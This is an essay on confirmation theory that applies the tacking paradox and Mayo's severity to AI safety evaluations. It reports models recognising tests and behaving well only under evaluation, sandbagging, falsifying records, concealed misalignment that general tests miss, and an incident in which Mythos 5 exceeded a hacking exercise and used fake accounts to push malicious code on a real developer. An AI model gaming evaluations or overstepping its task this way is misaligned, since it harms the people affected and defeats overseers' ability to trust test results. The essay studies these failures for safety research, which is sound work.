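One objection is that the answer changes with the competitor. The same test favours the bundle by a factor of 3 over "not infected, with group O". Similarly, the comet might favour Newton's theory plus cheese over a rival theory of gravity plus cheese. Chandler's solution therefore depends on a claim about which comparison people have in mind. That claim is plausible, because adding X to a hypothesis draws attention to X, but it is a psychological claim that nobody has tested experimentally.

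We also can't use the first row of the table to judge whether the evidence favours X. Suppose again that all false positives occur in people with group O. A positive result still has a probability of 0.9 for infected patients in either category, so it does not favour "infected, group O" over "infected, other group". But 330 of the 400 patients with group O now test positive, against 270 of the other 600, so a positive result favours "group O" over "another group" by 0.825 to 0.45. The comparison that explains the intuition about the bundle does not reflect this, because it includes only infected patients.

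Those last figures also depend on how common infection is in each blood group, so they bring priors back in, as does the last row in the table. The statistician Richard Royall, a leading advocate of the law of likelihood, restricts it to hypotheses that do not lump together several possibilities, which rules out such comparisons. In *Contrastive Confirmation* (2013), Chandler compares four probabilistic accounts of what it is for evidence to favour one hypothesis over another, and prefers the law of likelihood.

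Bandyopadhyay, Brittan and Taper (2016), in a chapter on the paradoxes of confirmation, use "confirmation" for a change in how strongly we should believe one hypothesis, and "evidence" for a comparison of two hypotheses by their likelihoods. In their treatment of Goodman's emeralds, green emeralds are equally probable whether all emeralds are green or only the observed ones are, so they are not evidence for either hypothesis over the other. We believe the first more strongly because we already know that emeralds do not change colour without a cause.

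The same treatment applies to a bundle with an irrelevant addition. The test confirms "infected, with group O" in their sense, but is not evidence for it against "infected, with another group". This is tidy, but the original theorem still holds, and the test still raises the bundle's probability. Anyone who disliked that result must settle for a second concept that works better.

The law of likelihood has trouble with hypotheses made to fit the data, as Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) argues. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. That result is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and has a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal. So under the law, the result favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Royall accepts this, and says we are reluctant to believe in the trick deck because its prior probability is low, which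 is a matter of belief and not of evidence. Mayo thinks an account of evidence should explain what is wrong without appealing to prior beliefs.

Bundles make the example worse. "The deck is normal, and the ace of diamonds is on top" also makes the result certain. The card favours this bundle over "the deck is normal" by a factor of 52, although it only proves one half of the bundle. Schurz's complaint about hypotheses that contain their own evidence therefore applies to the law of likelihood as much as to the usual Bayesian definition.

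### Would the test have exposed a mistake?

On Mayo's own account, we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is" (Mayo 2024). That probability is the severity of the test. It measures how often the method would catch the error, not how likely C is to be true.

The idea comes from Karl Popper, who held that a successful prediction corroborates a theory only if it results from a sincere attempt to overthrow the theory. Popper thought it impossible to formalize sincerity. Mayo thinks we can use the probabilities of error instead, without examining anyone's motives. In the trick-deck example, someone could have proposed a deck made entirely of whatever card came up. A perfect fit was therefore guaranteed even with a normal deck, so the trick-deck hypothesis has passed no test.

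Mayo (2018) applies this to a bundle of two claims, H and X. H is the claim that the sun's gravity bends light by the amount general relativity predicts, 1.75 arcseconds. X is the claim that the radioactivity of the water released into the Pacific from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within acceptable levels. Radio-astronomical data agree with H, and Mayo grants that the bundle fits them too. But nobody has measured the water, so the data would have been the same even if the water were dangerous. Mayo's term for this is "bad evidence, no test".

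Mayo argues formally that because the bundle entails the data, the probability of the data confirming the bundle is as high as it can be, even if the bundle is false. But entailment only settles what happens if the bundle is true. If general relativity were wrong about the bending of light, the data might well have come out differently, and the bundle would have failed. Mayo needs the narrower point made in a footnote, where the "real problem" is that the data have the same probability under "H and X" as under "H and not-X". The comparative solution relies on this same equality. Mayo also describes the procedure as a rule that once H is confirmed, one adds any consistent X and announces that the data confirm both. Applied after H has passed, that rule can never fail, whether or not X is true.

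In the infection example, an uninfected patient tests negative 70 per cent of the time, so the test has a fair chance of exposing a mistake about H. The bundle is also false if the patient is infected but has another blood group, and then the chance of a negative result is only 10 per cent, the rate at which the test misses infections. Of the 800 patients who do not fit the bundle, 380, or 47.5 per cent, test negative, but using this average requires knowing how common each mistake is, and Mayo's approach avoids assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The natural alternative is to take the worst case, which gives the bundle a severity of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for H.

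On this reading, the bundle and the added claim fail for slightly different reasons. A positive result fits "group O" no better than "another group", so it does not test X at all. The bundle does fit the result, and part of it has faced a real test, but that test could not have revealed that the other part was false. Mayo still concludes that there is no evidence for either X or the bundle.

Severity therefore restores something close to Hempel's special consequence condition. A test that would probably expose the bundle as false, whichever part was wrong, would probably expose it if X was wrong. So evidence for the whole bundle, in Mayo's sense, requires that someone has checked X. If we test each part separately and accept the bundle only when both pass, the bundle is about as severely tested as its less severely tested part. Typing the patient's blood therefore removes the bundle's weak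 spot, which a second infection test would leave unchecked.

Mayo argues that when a large theory predicts something correctly, we should not credit the parts that the test could not have found false. Sometimes nobody knows which parts those were until long after the experiment. In Mayo's medical example, a trial shows that a drug helps patients with diabetes, and someone reports that the trial confirms "this drug improves survival, and Roche's artificial knee is effective". A regulator who accepted that report would be making a serious mistake, even though the trial has made the joint claim more probable.

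### Bayesian replies

Mayo published an earlier version of the argument in a 2013 blog post, *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox*, and several Bayesians answered in the comments. One, posting as Corey, agreed that the data are not a severe test of the bundle, but argued that evidence strengthens a claim when it rules out one way the claim could be wrong. Mayo replied that a procedure of this kind makes errors more likely instead of ruling them out, but conceded that the two sides may be seeking different notions of evidence.

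An anonymous commenter made the same point with a two-step example. Suppose we establish a bundle by first ruling out that H is false and then ruling out that X is false. It seems natural to say that the first step partly confirms the bundle, and the rise in the bundle's probability represents this progress. On the worst-case reading of severity, the bundle's score does not improve until we begin the second step. But Mayo can still describe the halfway stage by saying that H has passed a severe test and nobody has tested X. That description is more useful than a single figure for the bundle, because we can see from it that X needs testing next.

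Another commenter offered a counterexample to the special consequence condition. If a coin lands heads, this supports the claim that it is double-headed, and so the claim that it and a second coin are both double-headed, but not the claim that the second coin is double-headed. Mayo denied the first step, arguing that one head is not good evidence of a double-headed coin because it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits one toss perfectly even when the hypothesis is false. Her reply is consistent, but it makes the dispute hard to settle because the two sides already disagree about evidence for single hypotheses. Vincenzo Crupi said that simple and compelling counterexamples show that the condition should not hold in general.

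A more serious objection to severity is that it ignores base rates, meaning how common a condition is among the people tested. Suppose a test detects every infection and wrongly flags 1 per cent of uninfected people. When someone tests positive, the claim that they are infected has passed a severe test, because an uninfected person would test negative 99 per cent of the time. But if only one person in a thousand is infected, then among 100,000 people the test flags 100 who are infected and 999 who are not. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of being infected. Critics conclude that severe tests can provide "good evidence" for claims that are very probably false.

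Dethier examines three of Mayo's replies. The first is that the objection does not show the method to be invalid. Dethier agrees, on the grounds that the charge of invalidity misunderstands both Mayo and classical statistics. The second is that error probabilities are what we care about when we test a hypothesis. Dethier finds this inconclusive, but thinks the critics have not shown error probabilities to be less relevant than final probabilities. The third, which Dethier considers the least decisive, is that Bayesians are the ones who get into trouble in these cases.

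The objection matters for bundles because people often have to act on a joint claim before anyone has tested all of it. June's news about the bar exam, that Laura passed or Sophie failed, would also have been true if Laura had passed and Sophie had failed, so it doesn't test the claim that both passed. It still made June's bet on both daughters worth more, and anyone offering to buy the bet would need to know that.

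## How far does a passed safety evaluation support claims it did not test?

Before releasing a new AI model, a company runs safety evaluations, such as tests of whether the model deceives its users or breaks into computers without permission. The company only observes how the model behaves during these tests. "This model is safe" therefore bundles the claim that the model behaves well during the tests (H) with the claim that it behaves the same way outside them (X).

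### Three kinds of system

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new system could be safe everywhere, well-behaved only in tests, or openly unsafe, meaning that it often misbehaves even in tests. A system of either of the first two kinds has a 95 per cent chance of passing an evaluation, and an openly unsafe system has a 20 per cent chance.

| Kind of system | Before | Chance of passing | After one pass | After three passes | Limit |
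|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Well-behaved only in tests | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Openly unsafe | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0 |

The overall chance of a pass is 0.57 + 0.095 + 0.06 = 0.725. A pass therefore multiplies the probabilities of "safe everywhere" and "well-behaved only in tests" by the same factor, 0.95 / 0.725, or about 1.31. "Safe everywhere" starts out six times as probable as "well-behaved only in tests" and remains so after any number of passes. (The columns for repeated passes assume that the results are independent for a system of a given kind.) As repeated passes all but rule out an openly unsafe system, the probability of "safe everywhere" approaches but never exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86.

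This is a case of conditional irrelevance because, once we assume the system behaves well under test (H), also assuming that it behaves the same elsewhere (X) does not change its chance of passing. More testing of H therefore cannot raise the probability of H and X together above P(X|H), which is 0.86.

A pass still lowers the probability that the system misbehaves outside the tests, from 0.40 to 0.21. Before the evaluation, a quarter of that risk came from the possibility that the system behaves well only in tests. The evaluation cannot detect this possibility, so its share of the remaining risk grows with each pass, to 61 per cent after one and 97 per cent after three.

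Whether a pass raises or lowers the probability of X alone depends on how we word X. As worded above, X is also true of an openly unsafe system, because it behaves the same way outside the test. A pass makes such a system less likely, so the probability of X drops slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87. If we reword X as "behaves well outside the test", its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.79. The bundle is the same under both wordings, as it was for the hospital that recorded "matched" patients, and the ceiling is also the same.

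Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related point without the formalism, warning that an evaluation may lose value as evidence if a model can tell tests from real use and adapts its behaviour. The experiments discussed below measure how models behave. Reading them as evidence for or against conditional irrelevance is an interpretation, not one of their findings.

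### Can systems recognise the tests?

To behave well only during tests, a system must be able to recognise them. In the illustration, the system could always do this. Suppose instead that it passes 95 per cent of the tests it recognises but only 20 per cent of the others, the same rate as an openly unsafe system.

| Share of tests it recognises | Its chance of passing | Odds of "safe everywhere" against "only in tests" after one pass |
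|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 6 to 1 |
| 96% | 0.92 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 5% | about 0.24 | 24 to 1 |

If the system fails to recognise even a few tests, the odds have no ceiling, because every further pass raises them. But at 96 per cent recognition it takes about 22 passes to double the odds, whereas at 5 per cent a single pass quadruples them. Repetition also helps only if the system's failures to recognise tests are independent. If it recognises one style of test every time, passing more tests in that style doesn't raise the odds.

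Real models are very good at recognising conventional tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected transcripts from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and asked separate copies of the model whether each came from a test or real use. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of the real conversations. They relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

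A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. GPT-5.2 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Williams and colleagues also counted how often it mentioned a test of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) in that reasoning. It did so in 26.8 per cent of samples from evaluations for scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes), 1.2 per cent of those from evaluations for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task), and 0.018 per cent of those from real conversations.

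In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports a much higher rate for a newer model. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure measures something different from the 96 per cent in the table. A model that suspected a test everywhere could not use its suspicion to behave well only in tests, and might behave well in real use too. The important measure is therefore how much more often a model suspects a test during tests than in real use. For GPT-5.2, the two rates are so far apart that a model could easily act on the difference.

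Models can learn to recognise evaluations without being deliberately taught. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a stage of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3. The stage included no alignment tasks, but the rate at which o3 mentioned alignment testing in alignment evaluations rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within months.

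Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, a slightly smaller share than for real ones. If they were equally hard for a dangerous system to recognise, passing them would be evidence of the kind in the table's last row.

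### Recognising a test and acting on it

A system could recognise every test and still behave the same way everywhere. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance" and distinguishes it from evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests. High awareness alone therefore does not disprove invariance. The evidence against invariance comes from experiments that change what a model believes about being tested and measure what it then does.

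In one such experiment, summarised in the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions and then edited the models' written reasoning. Removing awareness of being tested from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. So part of the good behaviour in those tests depended on the models recognising that they were being tested. But even without that awareness, the models took no covert action most of the time, unlike the all-or-nothing behaviour in the illustration.

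Another method acts on a model's internal activity instead of its text. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card (the safety document a company publishes with a model) in which Anthropic describes suppressing an internal signal associated with being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a rate higher than that of the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other such signals had much smaller effects.

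The largest shift came when peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task that gave Claude models a tempting way to cheat. The sentence, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the main comparison uses only one task.

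The same post describes a case in which passing tests for cheating would have been poor evidence that a model did not lie. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments in peralice's wider benchmark, and its average cheating rate was about 10 per cent, against about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers its own code used, and peralice had the impression that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

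Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models behaved worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, improving the results when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was incorrect.

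This is compatible with peralice's result. The line added to Fable's task mentions a benchmark, but it also indicates that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to stating the purpose. If the purpose is what matters, evaluators who measure only whether a model suspects a test are measuring the wrong thing.

Hsu and Arnesen's finding suggests that these tests make models look worse than they are, but this can also make repeated passes weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe system passes only 70 per cent of the time because it sometimes misreads what the test is about, while a system that behaves well only in tests has learned what evaluators want and passes 95 per cent of the time. With the same priors as before, the probability of "safe everywhere" rises from 0.60 to 0.73 after one pass and 0.74 after two, then falls to 0.70 after three and keeps falling. Conditional irrelevance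 no longer holds, because each pass now favours the system that has learned the test over the safe one, so a long enough run of passes without a failure would be grounds for suspicion.

Companies have so far published more about models' awareness of being tested than about the effects of that awareness. cheema reports that, according to Mythos 5.2's system card, awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. However, cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the test results.

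Such an estimate would also be hard to check from tests alone, because the check requires comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour elsewhere. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that behavioural measures of evaluation awareness need data from real use, and that indirect measures, such as reading a model's internal activity, need the same data to show that they work.

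### The case of Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 passed its alignment assessment and then misbehaved badly in a different setting. When the model was released in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always mention it.

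AISI later gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", which its *System Card* (2026) for the next version attributes to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

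In X, "outside the test" covers every situation that the original assessment left out, including other tests, so bad behaviour in any one of them makes X false. The misbehaviour here occurred during a test, so "well-behaved only in tests" would be the wrong description of this case.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

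The second result matters more for the excuse. "Misbehaves only when it believes nobody real can be hurt" and "misbehaves when it has a goal to reach" both predict the original incident, so the incident could not distinguish between them. The direct questions could distinguish between them, at least partly, and the answers count against the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

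Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. As in the illustration, both explanations predict better results, so repeating the same tests would not settle the dispute. Tests that the models cannot recognise as evaluations might settle it, because only the awareness explanation predicts that the improvement would disappear.

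### Does the test measure the right thing?

A safety test might measure something other than safety even if no system could recognise it as a test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the trait of interest. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) from papers at leading conferences.

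Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1 per cent of the total, often targeted traits with disputed definitions, such as "harmlessness".

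Bean and colleagues reviewed published benchmarks and found that 61.2 per cent of the papers treated the trait they measured as a composite of several others. They advise measuring the components separately, since a single score for "harmlessness" can hide the fact that nobody tested one of them. The review stops at 2024 and most of its benchmarks test abilities rather than safety, so it is only indirect evidence about the evaluations that companies now run before a release.

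Williams and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing pre-release results with what models later did in ChatGPT. One of OpenAI's usual evaluations consists of real prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. This evaluation predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, no better than guessing, while the simulated conversations predicted it in 12. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a model's score on deliberately difficult prompts can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in ordinary use.

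The simulations also gave useful estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur. Across three releases and 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which have little to do with deception.

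A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, did about as well overall as the simulations. It gave the closer estimate in 9 of 20 categories, and its average score was no worse, though the simulations had smaller errors in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So the record of a similar model in real use can be strong evidence about a new one. That evidence bears directly on X, and passing a conventional evaluation does not provide it.

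Even the simulations leave parts of the bundle untested. The main study covered only single replies and excluded business customers, file attachments and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues showed that the agent can also be tested by simulation, using a second model to imitate the results of its commands. When the second model had access to the original code and past results, another model trying to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

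### Do safety traits go together?

All of this weakens the link between tested and untested behaviour. But there is also evidence for a link, because good behaviour in different areas may have a common cause, as the orbits of Mars and Earth do.

Let H be the claim that a system refuses to help with cyberattacks, and X the claim that it does not deceive its users. Each has a prior probability of 0.7. An evaluation tests only H. The system passes with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, whether or not X is true.

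| | Unrelated traits | Correlated traits |
|---|---|---|
| P(X\|H), the ceiling on the bundle | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Both traits, before the pass | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Both traits, after the pass | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| X, before the pass | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| X, after the pass | 0.70 | 0.84 |

If the tested and untested traits are correlated, a pass also supports the untested one, and the ceiling rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Evidence for the higher ceiling has to come from something other than further passes, such as research on how these traits arise.

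The best-known research of this kind concerns emergent misalignment. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, or extra training, on one narrow kind of material, which in the original experiment was computer code with security flaws. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone were not enough to produce it. The intentions the examples implied seem to have mattered.

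*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks for the common cause inside the model. It reports that bad training data from four unrelated areas act through the same small set of internal directions, which exist before fine-tuning and which the paper associates with a "persona", a character the model can adopt. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Because these interventions both removed and created the effect, they are better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation between test scores would be.

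*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four openly available models. Strengthening single internal features, some related to sarcasm, deception or manipulation, produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. Adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal.

Broad misalignment of this type is easy to catch. If a system gave misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time, independently on each question, it would have only about a 4 per cent chance of answering ten questions without a misaligned answer. So a short, general test can be strong evidence against broad misalignment, including in areas the test never mentions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so the real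 chance would depend on which questions were chosen.

These experiments support untested safety claims less than they first appear to. They show that training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. A passed evaluation shows good behaviour in one area, which supports good behaviour elsewhere only to the extent that bad behaviour elsewhere would also have shown up in the tested area. Some kinds of misalignment might start in an untested area and stay there.

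Researchers have produced models that come close to this. *Knowingly Wrong* describes 2026 work on models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts are present. Mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, or telling the model during training to produce the bad behaviour (inoculation prompting) all hid the misalignment from general evaluations, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training material. A company that applied one of these fixes could turn an openly unsafe system into one that behaves well only in tests, and passing a general test would then look like proof that the fix had worked.

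Safety traits can also move in opposite directions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version of o3 from late in its abilities training with the released model, which had also been through alignment training. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent in a test of falsifying records, but rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Anyone who inferred from the first result that sandbagging had also fallen would have been wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the broadly misaligned persona in the earlier version, despite its high rates of misaligned actions in several tests.

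Even the large improvement in the falsification test has two possible explanations. The share of samples in which the model reasoned about graders and oversight fell along with the misconduct, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. They were still working on a way to distinguish between the two.

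Agreement between models' scores on different safety tests does not by itself show that the tests measure a genuine safety trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the logic of comparing scores for tests of ability. Scores on tests of the same trait should rise and fall together, apart from the errors peculiar to each test, and should be less closely related to scores on tests of other traits. But a model that recognises safety tests can do well on all of them for that reason, which would produce the same agreement between scores as a genuine safety trait.

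In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including more resistance to misuse, fewer risky actions on the model's own initiative, and much less flattery of users. It also reports that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. We would expect these traits to improve together if safety traits are correlated, but greater awareness of being evaluated could also have contributed. Correlations between traits in real use would be more informative, because a model has fewer tests to recognise there.

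Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about pervasive and context-dependent unknown misalignment, and it lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Its case against pervasive misalignment draws on the results of the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and an examination of how the company trained the new ones. Unlike another pass on the same evaluation, evidence about training and earlier models can change P(X|H).

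## How should a safety argument support a bundled claim?

A developer who says a system is safe makes many claims at once, and no single evaluation bears on all of them. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power handle the same problem by writing a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The writer divides one top claim into subclaims, and keeps dividing those until each is narrow enough to check against its own evidence.

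AI developers are still learning how to support bundled claims with safety arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that they had no ready-made method to adopt. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues present safety cases as a way to act on the plans in companies' safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or reactors.

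### Giving each claim its own evidence

AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* is for systems that are too weak to do serious harm in cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and another is that it poses no risk of novel ones. After the Mythos 5 incident, nobody could make an inability argument for the strongest models, but arguments that rely on safeguards can use the same structure of claim and subclaims.

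Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, extended the second branch with invented details. One of their claims is that the developer could detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- the developer revises the safety case in the time allowed;
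- the developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that it is no longer safe.

A successful shutdown drill supports the third subclaim but not the first, because a company that is good at switching a system off may still fail to notice that it should. Readers could easily miss this if someone described the drill only as evidence for the seven-day claim. Once the subclaims are written out, readers can see that the first has no evidence yet.

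Barrett and colleagues follow a method called Assurance 2.0, in which if one claim lacks adequate support, every claim above it counts as unsupported, including the top claim. The drill still makes the top claim more probable, as the Bayesian theorems imply, but nobody may treat that claim as established until all of its parts have adequate support. This rule is close to Mayo's view that a test of H is no evidence for H and X together, and Bayesians can accept it as a rule about when to rely on a claim.

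Developers can also divide the argument by stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

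At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The safety argument therefore depends little on the claim that the model behaves well outside tests. It depends on that claim much more once staff start using the model, which can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Evidence that the isolation works does not apply to this stage, so OpenAI requires new tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier work with Codex.

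### Measuring the evidence for each claim

Assurance 2.0 is one of the few engineering methods that use the confirmation measures philosophers argue about. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) use them to check that the evidence for each claim at the bottom of the argument is stronger than some threshold. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the method, gives the Keynes measure, which is the logarithm of r, and Good's measure, which is the logarithm of l. Irrelevant evidence scores 0 on both. Barrett and colleagues also list d, under the name of the philosopher Ellery Eells.

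These measures stop a developer from citing a test in support of a claim that was just as probable without it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, which Good's measure captures. Swapping a claim with its denial changes only the sign of Good's measure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a measure with this kind of symmetry because it makes assessors consider how the evidence might count against the claim.

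Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example from software. Unreachable code, such as a debugging routine that engineers have switched off, is a hazard because a fault could switch it back on. The argument that a program has none takes two steps:

1. The test results support a claim about what engineers measured, namely that the tests exercised a specified share of the code.
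2. That claim supports a useful one, that the program contains no unreachable code.

The second step depends on a side-claim, for example that the engineers measured coverage on the code the computer runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of programs without unreachable code would reach the specified coverage, and 5 per cent of programs with such code would. Then the likelihood ratio l is 18, so the evidence discriminates well. Bloomfield and Rushby then measure confidence by the posterior probability instead, which is about 0.95 if the prior is 0.5. If the engineers are 98 per cent sure of the side-claim, they multiply the two figures and get 0.93.

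The dispute between r and l matters less here than for bundles, because an assessor who scores each part separately will find on either measure that the evidence has no bearing on an irrelevant part. But Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how high a score must be, so assessors have to set their own thresholds.

The choice of alternative matters more. In the illustration with three kinds of system, a pass is 4.75 times as probable for a system that is safe everywhere as for an openly unsafe one, but equally probable for a safe system and one that behaves well only in tests. If assessors group the two unsafe kinds together, the ratio is about 2.5, and they could take the pass as useful evidence without noticing this difference. The slides describe Good's measure as comparing a claim with a counterclaim, or "defeater", which is a specific reason to doubt the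 claim. Assessors who calculate this measure separately for each defeater will find the one that the test cannot detect.

### Combining confidence in the parts

Suppose a top claim is true exactly when five subclaims are all true, and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each. The probability of the top claim then depends on how the subclaims are related.

| Relation between the five subclaims | Probability that all are true |
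|---|---|
| No two can be false together | 0.75 |
| Independent | about 0.77 |
| All true together or all false together | 0.95 |

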